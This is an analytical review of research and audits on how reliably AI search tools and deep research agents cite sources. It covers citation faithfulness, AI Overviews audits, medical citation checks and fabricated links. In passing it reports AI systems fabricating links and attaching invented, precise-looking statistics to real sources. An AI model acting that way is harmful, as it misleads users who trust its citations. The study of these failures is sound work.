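The raters in these studies judged whether a source supported an answer, which they could often do without knowing the subject. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead recruited 484 specialists in 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The specialists wrote questions from their own work, such as how to treat a particular stage of oesophageal cancer, and then judged, sentence by sentence, the answers from Bing Chat and several systems built on GPT-4.

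The specialists called only slightly more than half of the claims definitely correct, though they called many others probably correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call a claim definitely correct when they have little time to decide, which seems plausible.

Support was weakest in medicine and law, where errors are most dangerous. About 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked complete support. Around 51% of medical claims cited a source that the specialists did not consider fully reliable. One system answered a question about breast cancer using a comment on a blog. A layperson could notice that a source is a blog comment, but would find it harder to tell a good medical website from a mediocre one.

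Specialists also notice when an accurate synthesis offers little insight. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), three AI tools each wrote a synthesis of all 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but with little insight. In a separate task, the tools misclassified between 40% and 79% of the articles that mention the plume only in passing, labelling them as substantial treatments of it. A citation to such an article could pass a check for support and still mislead the reader about how thoroughly the article covers the plume.

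### Three ways to produce a citation

Attributed Question Answering and ExpertQA both compared the three methods described earlier: citing from memory, citing while writing from retrieved pages, and adding citations afterwards.

| Method | Answers with support in Attributed QA (%) | Answers matching the reference in Attributed QA (%) | Specialists' findings in ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 46.0 | 50.1 | Over 60% of cited pages did not match the claim |
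| While writing from retrieved pages | 65.5 | 41.1 | More complete support, but no citation for 18% of claims that needed one |
| Added afterwards | 55.6 | 49.5 | A citation for every claim, but more incomplete support |

GPT-4's citations from memory often looked convincing. For a medical claim, it might give an address on the US National Institutes of Health website, but the address often led nowhere or to a page about something else. The system that cited from memory in Attributed Question Answering had an easier task. Bohnet and colleagues had trained it to name Wikipedia pages, and a search program then chose the paragraph.

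A system can support its answers well without losing accuracy, although the middle columns seem to suggest that writing from retrieved pages makes answers less accurate. Another version of the same system matched the reference answer 53.3% of the time and had support for 63.3% of its answers. Matching is also a crude measure, because it counts correct answers as wrong if their wording differs from the reference or if the correct answer has changed since someone wrote the reference.

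Adding citations afterwards did much worse on ASQA, a part of ALCE, where recall was 26.7%, than in Attributed Question Answering. This is probably because ASQA asks for whole sentences. A search can often find a paragraph that contains the right name or date, but is less likely to find one that supports everything in a sentence the model wrote without looking at any source.

### Citations that did not cause the answer

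When a system adds citations after writing an answer, the cited page can support the answer without having influenced it, just as a person who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can look up an encyclopedia article to cite.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped produce the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved pages.) They point out that a model can cite unfaithfully even when it has retrieved pages to work from. For example, it might state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then scan the pages for one to cite. If it chooses a page that says so, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it chooses a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin"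 appears there, the citation is incorrect.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite sources, to see how easily matching words could prompt a citation. They pasted short phrases from its answers into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it came from an unrelated search and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

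In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

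They also ran the same test without the pasted words as a control. In one version, they pasted the words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage again 100% of the time without the pasted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so these repeat citations are not evidence that the pasted words attracted them. In the main version, where the model had not cited the passage for the claim before, the pasted words attracted the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions.

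The test measures how often pasted words can move a citation, so it doesn't support Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. A model that used the Ledger passage to work out its answer but misplaced the citation afterwards would count as unfaithful. A model that answered from memory and happened to ignore the pasted words would count as faithful. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

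van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket after its answer. Values that change this preference are part of how the model decides to cite.

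Citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Swapping the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both runs. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run partly in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

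This evidence comes from one small model and very simple questions. The irrelevant documents were random facts of a similar form, so a shared name was usually enough to identify the useful document. A harder test might include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, and the model might then rely on more than the name.

### Whether this matters to someone who only wants to check

It mostly doesn't matter to a reader who opens the cited page whether the model got the claim from that page or from memory. If the page says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the reader has evidence for the claim either way. If the model picked the page because a name matched, and the page doesn't contain the claim, the reader can see that.

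Some systems write an answer first and then search for a source to support it. In the best system of this kind that Bohnet and colleagues tested, the search query contained both the question and the model's answer, and the program then chose a passage that included the answer's exact words. Such a search favors pages that agree with the answer, so it can find a page that supports a popular myth without showing the reader the pages that reject it.

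In the earlier example with invented numbers, seeing one page that made a claim raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. Suppose instead that the system searched for a page to support an answer it already had, and that such a search succeeds 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% should then reach only 61%. Neither reader can tell from the page how the system found it. Models that write from retrieved pages can have a milder form of this problem if they pick whichever page agrees with what they learned in training.

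Faithfulness also matters to people who can't or don't check citations. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters most in law and medicine, where the documents are hard to understand. A patient who can't follow a cited trial might reasonably be reassured by thinking the answer at least came from it, and an unfaithful citation makes that reassurance baseless. But even a faithful citation would not protect the patient much, because the model could have used the trial and misinterpreted it.

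### Training for better citations

Many search agents now learn through reinforcement learning with a simple reward, in which a program checks whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents trained from the same Qwen model and found no sign that this training made their citations more faithful. The pasted words attracted citations about as often as before, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. It also gave every model the same five passages, so it did not test whether the agents had learned to find better pages.

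The result is not very surprising, since the reward ignores citations. GopherCite's reward did include whether sources supported the answer, and reinforcement learning raised its share of good first attempts on ELI5 from 36% to 46%, though with only 121 questions the margins of error overlap. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) instead trains the reasoning between retrieval and answer, on the grounds that a correct, well-supported answer may not depend on the retrieved pages.

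Van Dort and Heuss changed a model's citations without training it. When they amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promote citing, it supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed on simple questions. On questions that needed several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still too low to be useful in practice.

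### What the requirement costs

The clearest drawback of requiring citations is that models leave more questions unanswered. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to use only the five passages provided and end every sentence with exactly one citation, or say "I don't know" if they couldn't. The models declined between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. In ExpertQA, GPT-4 declined no questions without retrieval, 23% when it had to answer from Google results, and 38% when it had to use a smaller collection of web pages.

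Some of those refusals were surely right, because a model that answers everything will also answer questions it knows nothing about. But the specialists also marked only 73% to 80% of the answers from retrieved pages as useful, compared with 87% to 89% of the answers that GPT-4 wrote without retrieval. These percentages exclude refusals, so the gap would be wider if refusals counted as not useful. Malaviya and colleagues blame retrieved pages that were not very relevant, which suggests that better search would narrow the gap.

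Citing sources seems to reduce fluency little, if at all. In ALCE, ChatGPT's answers scored 66.6 for fluency when written from passages and 52.7 when written without them. Gao and colleagues treat the fluency score only as a rough check because it is sensitive to length and style. The answers written from passages were also no less accurate.

A requirement to cite also limits an answer to pages the system can access. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to search for the 102 articles on the Spanish plume, the best tool found 42. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, that tool found 82, and another tool went from 15 to 79. A reader without a library login may be unable to open many of the extra articles.

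## Audits of search answers: how often the cited page supports the claim

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid raters, who had passed a qualifying test, judged the answers sentence by sentence. They took about four minutes to judge an answer with citations.

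On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). The engines differed a lot:

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
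| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat's recall was so low because it often gave no citation at all. Without YouChat, average recall would have been 65%.

Raters scored usefulness before they looked at any sources, and they gave the highest score to the engine with the worst citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, but this is based on only the four pairs of averages in the table, and the usefulness scores differ by less than a third of a point.

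The proposed explanation is more convincing than the correlation itself. Engines that copied text from their sources tended to have more accurate citations, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which didn't help the person asking.

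### AI Overviews in the spring of 2026

In the most detailed recent audit, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches on Google from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. This worked for 7,491 overviews, which contained 98,020 claims, about 13 each.

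The model gave every claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A page reports exactly this. | 84.6 |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only loosely or by inference | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. One page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gives the usual length. | 4.4 |
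| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. Netflix dates the film to 2024, The Hollywood Reporter to 2023. | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A page explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit. | 2.7 |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. The pages name only other sellers. | 7.0 |

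Xu and colleagues count clear and vague claims as consistent with the sources, which leaves 11.0% inconsistent. A stricter auditor could reasonably fail the vague claims too, since no page gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, for example. That would raise the figure to 15.4%. A more lenient auditor might pass the ambiguous claims, since at least one page supports each of them, which would lower it to 9.6%.

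### How far to trust the 11%

Two graduate students checked how the model had split 100 overviews into claims. They found that 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty and that the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The audit did not test whether sources supported the missed facts.

Two annotators also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They upheld all 60 verdicts of ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, so the model doesn't seem to raise many false alarms. The two mistakes were one clear and one vague verdict, both too generous. The review is much less informative about problems the model missed, because one mistake in 20 clear verdicts is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, and clear verdicts make up 85% of the total. Some of those mistakes would only move a claim from clear to vague, which still counts as consistent,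 but the 11% figure is still uncertain.

The choice of searches also limits what the figure covers. Trending searches are mostly about news and entertainment, and just over half of these were about sports. Health had the best result of the 19 topics, with 94.8% of claims consistent, but that result is based on just 74 overviews. All the searches came from one location in Virginia, so results elsewhere may differ.

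Some of the 11% is probably due to the audit itself. The program didn't read social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations. It also read some pages hours or days after Google had written the overview. By then weather forecasts had changed, which is the main reason only 48.2% of claims under "Climate" passed.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the inconsistent share could fall to about 5.3% if the unread social media pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them. That figure is too low under their own definitions, because a claim that one cited page contradicts and an unread video supports would move from incorrect to ambiguous, which still counts as inconsistent. If the unread pages make only the omitted claims consistent, the share falls to 6.7%.

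In its summary of the audit, WashU (2026) describes the 11% as an upper limit because of the unread and outdated pages. That ignores reasons the figure might be too low, including overly generous verdicts. The most important reason is that the model compared each claim with every page the overview cited, typically about eight, not only the page linked beside it. Suppose an overview gives a film's budget and links to an interview with the director that never mentions money. The claim still passes if the budget appears on a page the overview cited for something else.

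A reader who follows only the nearest link would therefore fail to find support more often than the audit did. The 11% figure also doesn't measure citation precision, because the audit did not test individual links. The most common fault was a claim that appeared on none of the eight pages, and a reader would have to read all of them to be sure of that.

### Why whole answers fail more often than single claims

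Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58.1% of overviews. If an overview made 13 claims, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.89^13, or about 78%.

Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. The rest of the gap suggests that unsupported claims tend to occur together. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, fewer than half of the claims were consistent with the sources, and in 64 none were. If unsupported claims occurred independently and every overview had 13 claims, only one or two overviews would fall below half. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Searches that return the wrong pages could explain this pattern, because everything the model then writes may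 lack support.

"11% of claims" and "58% of overviews" describe the same results, and a headline writer can choose either. The figure for overviews also depends on their length, so a company could improve it by writing shorter ones, without making any single claim more likely to be supported.

### Medical answers

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a similar checker for medicine. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic (written for patients), UpToDate (written for doctors) and Reddit's AskDocs forum. Five models answered the questions and cited sources, and GPT-4 compared each statement with every source in the same answer.

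GPT-4 with web search did best. Its sources supported 69.4% of its statements, and they supported every statement in 54.3% of its answers. For the four models without web access, sources supported between 14% and 42% of statements. The later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, much the same share as for GPT-4.

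About 31% of statements from GPT-4 with search lacked support, compared with 11% for AI Overviews, but much of the difference may come from answers with no sources. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them, and every statement in those answers counted as unsupported. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation. If the GPT-4 answers without sources were about as long as the others, they account for roughly 20 of the 31 percentage points. About 87% of statements in the remaining answers would then have had support, which is close to the 89% for AI Overviews.

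Any reader can see that an answer has no links, but finding out that a link doesn't support a claim takes work.

Support also varied widely with the type of question. When GPT-4 used search, its sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only around 30% of its answers to the Reddit ones. GPT-4 had written each Mayo Clinic question from a page that answered it, so a suitable source existed. The Reddit questions, which are probably closer to what a worried patient would ask, were more open-ended and often had no clear answer.

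To test the checker, three doctors independently judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. The checker agreed with the majority of the doctors 88.0% of the time, while two doctors agreed 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the checker had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

The checker therefore agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with one another. But the doctors, despite their training, disagreed on about one pair in seven. This suggests that judging support isn't easy, at least in medicine, and that small differences between medical audits aren't very meaningful.

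### The Oumi analysis and Google's objection

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI, because each question has a known answer. It could therefore measure whether the overviews were accurate as well as whether the cited pages supported them.

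In the second test, about 91% of Google's AI Overviews contained the correct answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%.

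If these figures are right, an unsupported claim is weak evidence that the main answer is wrong. In the second test, about 51% of all overviews were correct but not fully supported (0.91 × 0.56), and 9% were wrong. Even if every wrong overview lacked full support, 85% of the overviews without full support would have contained the correct answer. The same calculation gives 68% for Gemini 2. Oumi graded only the answer to the question, so the unsupported details in a correct overview could still be false.

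Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes", according to The Indian Express. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble real searches. Wrong answers in the test could distort the 91% figure but not the 67%, because Oumi measured support by comparing claims with the cited text, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

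The complaint that the questions are unlike real searches is stronger. Few people search for facts as obscure as those in SimpleQA, and more pages probably cover what they do search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version that Google prefers are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That helps answer the complaint about errors, but the corrected version is made up of about a quarter of the original questions, so it is no more typical of real searches.

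Oumi's results also call for caution because, as Oumi acknowledges, Google's model may have used text elsewhere on the page that Oumi's checker did not see. Links in AI Overviews often point to a particular passage, and Oumi gave its checker only that passage, the page title and the address. For example, an overview might give a chemist's birth year and birthplace but link to a sentence containing only the year. If the birthplace appears three paragraphs further down, the claim fails Oumi's test but passes the one at Washington University. Oumi's test is closer to what a hurried reader sees after clicking, and the Washington University test is closer to what a patient reader would find.

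Oumi also sells the technology behind its checker, and this version was not public. Oumi reports that a person who checked the verdicts by hand found very few mistakes, but the sample was only 25 accurate overviews.

The press estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is almost certainly too high, because it applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, and most searches may not produce an AI overview. If overviews appeared as often as they did for Xu and colleagues' trending searches (13.7%), there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That figure still assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

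### Tests of attribution

Some widely quoted figures about AI citations don't measure whether the cited page supports the claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, even though pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original article among the first three results.

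The test shows whether a tool can trace a passage to the outlet that published it, which matters a great deal to publishers but less to someone checking a claim. For example, some tools cited copies of articles on other websites. A copy is the wrong source for identifying who published the story, but it can support a claim about the story just as well as the original.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%.

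The sourcing category included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so an answer could fail for giving no source or for crediting a broadcaster with something the broadcaster never reported. The 31% therefore includes cases where the cited page didn't support the claim, but it is not an estimate of how often that happens.

### Why the figures differ so widely

The table compares the main results, with the share that failed each audit's own test.

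| Audit | What it tested | Evidence it checked | What it counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, 2023 | Pages cited for that sentence | Sentences | 48.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 with search, 2024 | All pages cited in the answer | Statements | 30.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same answers | The same pages | Answers | 45.7% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, early 2026 | Linked passages | Claims | 33% |
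| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | All cited pages except social media | Claims | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | The same overviews | The same pages | Overviews | 58.1% |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Eight search tools, 2025 | The original article | Attempts to identify an article | Over 60% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Four assistants, 2025 | Journalists' assessment of sourcing | Answers | 31% |

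Some of the fall from 48.5% to 11.0% since 2023 is probably progress, but Liu and colleagues also set a harder test. They counted a sentence as supported only if the pages cited for it supported every part. If every sentence in today's overviews contained two claims, each with an independent 11% chance of failing, scoring whole sentences would raise the failure rate to about 21%. Oumi also found that support got worse between late 2025 and early 2026, so newer models don't always do better.

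The gap between 33% and 11% is the hardest to explain, because both figures are for AI Overviews collected only weeks apart. Oumi used harder questions, less of each page and a different checker. Each difference could contribute to the gap, but neither audit varied them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Running both checkers on the same overviews, first with passages and then with whole pages, would answer most of the question with fairly little work.

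The choice of searches affects how often overviews appear and how long they are, as well as how difficult the questions are. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 older Google searches for information, and 57.8% produced an overview, compared with 13.7% of the trending searches. Their overviews averaged 83 words, less than a third as long as Agnoli and colleagues' health overviews, so a smaller share of them would contain an unsupported claim even if the failure rate per claim were the same.

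Accuracy also depends on the task. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three current AI tools the full text of 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each. Codex and Claude Code quoted every passage word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations. So some current tools can quote perfectly when given a document and told to quote it. A search tool has to find the right pages first and then paraphrase or combine them, which probably causes most of the faults that the audits found.

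Washington University's figures are the best available guide to AI Overviews because they cover many topics and come from checking claims against whole cited pages. Roughly one claim in ten appears to have no support anywhere in the cited pages, and more than half of overviews appear to contain at least one such claim. Oumi's figure of one in three may be more accurate for obscure facts, or for readers who look only at the linked passage.

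### How often human authors misquote

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the references cited for them. On average, 16.9% of the citations were inaccurate, and about half of those errors were serious.

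The 11% figure for AI Overviews doesn't show that they cite more accurately than medical researchers, because the medical studies compared each statement with the particular reference its author chose, whereas a claim in an overview could be supported by any of about eight pages. The nearest equivalent for AI is citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that about 25% of the citations they checked did not support their sentences. The 2026 audits of AI Overviews didn't measure citation precision, so we don't know whether overviews now do better or worse than human authors.

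AI answers can also repeat human errors and cite sources for them. The paper that first described the Spanish plume, the weather pattern in Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles call the plume itself warm and moist, and one of the AI-written syntheses repeated the mistake.

The audit of AI Overviews itself misquotes a source. Xu and colleagues cite the 2025 SourceCheckup article for the finding that between 50% and 90% of *statements* were not fully supported. In that article's abstract, Wu and colleagues give that range for whole *responses*, and the figure for statements from GPT-4o with web search is about 30%. A reader who searched the abstract for "50%" would find the same numbers in a very similar sentence and could easily conclude that the citation was accurate.

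## Long research reports, broken links and unreliable pages

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted an average of 113 links in each report from a 2025 version of Google's deep research agent, and 41 in each report from OpenAI's. At one minute per link, checking the Google report would take almost two hours. Hardly anyone will do that, so most readers have to rely on a few spot checks or on someone else's audit.

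### Three tests for each citation

In May 2026, researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) published *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of 14 models. They connected the models to web search and had them write cited reports in answer to 130 research questions. A program then paired every link with the sentences it seemed to cover, fetched the page and applied three tests:

1. The link works if the page opens. Missing pages, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors all fail.
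2. The page is relevant if a language model judges that it covers the same topic as the claim.
3. The facts match if a language model judges that the page supports the numbers, dates and other assertions in the claim, or is at least consistent with them. A page fails if it contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge unsure.

These are the results for half of the models:

| Model | Links that worked (%) | Relevant pages (%) | Matching facts (%) |
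|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the facts matched the linked pages in only 39% to 77% of cases. The three open-source models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, and their facts matched in 24% to 51% of cases.

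Readers who glanced at the pages GPT-5.4 cited would almost always be reassured, but its facts matched those pages less than half of the time. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

### The effect of searching more

The researchers also varied how much two of the models could search by capping their tool calls (single actions such as running a search) at seven levels between 2 and 150.

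| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, matching facts (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, matching facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The rates of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers conclude that models suffer from information overload, in which they keep finding suitable pages but mix up their contents as the number of pages grows.

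The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and judging by the percentages, some may have been small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations (11 out of 14), in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. The later fall from 46% to 17% is more reliable, because those percentages are possible only with at least 98 and 120 citations respectively. But GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where models from the big companies made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is higher than its score in this experiment at any setting of 10 or more calls, so the exact shape of the decline is doubtful.

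There is also a less worrying explanation for part of it. A model that has read fifty pages rather than two can write sentences that combine several of them, but the test compares each sentence with only one page at a time.

### Why other audits report higher scores

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) makes that objection to *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a widely used set of 100 research tasks that also scores each citation separately. Two citations that support a sentence only together could both fail, although Liu and colleagues would count them.

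The PwC audit also lowers its scores by applying a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, citation precision is 100%, because the only citation supports its sentence, and citation recall is 33%. The PwC program would treat the two missing citations as wrong ones, so only one of three pairs of sentence and page would pass, and it would report 33% for matching facts.

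Long pages may also have caused errors. For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the fact check used the same cutoff. If it did, a correct figure from page 30 of a government report would count as absent. The judge could also be wrong in either direction. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts while adjusting it but don't report how often they agreed.

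Audits without the rule about earlier sentences report much higher figures. *DeepResearch Bench* measures citation accuracy, the share of citations whose linked page supports the claim, which is close to citation precision. The system built for *A Tale of Two Graphs* scored 90.5% on this measure, though its developers ran the test themselves. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, an outside team measured a citation precision of 87.6% for Nvidia's open-source system AI-Q on the benchmark's 50 English tasks. AI-Q's citation recall was only 64.5%, which means that more than a third of the sentences that needed support didn't have it.

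Scores also depend on what the user asks for. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) found that citation accuracy fell for most systems when the benchmark's prompts were rewritten to make stricter demands about facts and citations. Asking a model to be more careful about its sources therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be, although the stricter prompts may have made the tasks harder.

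The PwC figures probably understate how often a link supports the sentence next to it. They may be a fair guide for a reader who assumes that a link covers the whole paragraph, as is natural when the paragraph has only one link.

### Which part of the system makes the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, traces unsupported sentences in the reports of three open-source deep research systems back to the component that caused them. On 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

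The researchers started from each unsupported sentence in a finished report and worked backwards. They compared the sentence with the material that the last component in the chain had received. If that material didn't support the sentence, the component had invented something. If the material did support it, but the component had dropped a citation or used a note that never had one, they recorded a citation mistake. If the component had made neither mistake, they moved one step back and repeated the comparison, until they found an error or reached the original page.

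In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, the component that assembles the final report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes, which readers cannot open, instead of web pages.

The 84.7% may exaggerate the orchestrator's share. The search stops at the first error it meets, and it begins with the orchestrator. If a researcher component garbles a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator gets the blame. Tested alone, AI-Q's researcher components made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. (Many of those sentences never reach a final report, which also helps to explain the difference.)

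When each component was tested separately, those that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in between 0.9% of sentences (MS-Agent) and 14.9% (TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model). AI-Q's equivalent summarized all the results of a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. This fits the PwC finding that models do worse with more material, and it suggests that many of the mistakes come from combining documents.

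The researchers therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the original pages instead of the notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. In a separate trial, telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors on the recall figures are around four points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The method is also approximate, as the program chose the same label as people did for 76% of the 50 sentences they classified by hand.

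TrajectoryKit's failures were the worst for a reader because its orchestrator often attached invented, precise-looking statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a good report can have bad citations, which a reader who judges it by depth and polish would miss.

### Links to pages that never existed

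If a link is dead, someone checking the claim can often find a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, which isn't possible if the link was fabricated and the page never existed.

Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 links that ten models and agents had produced for the DeepResearch Bench tasks. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine and counted it as dead if the archive had ever saved the page, and as fabricated if it had not.

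| System | Links tested | Failed (%) | Fabricated (%) | Dead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

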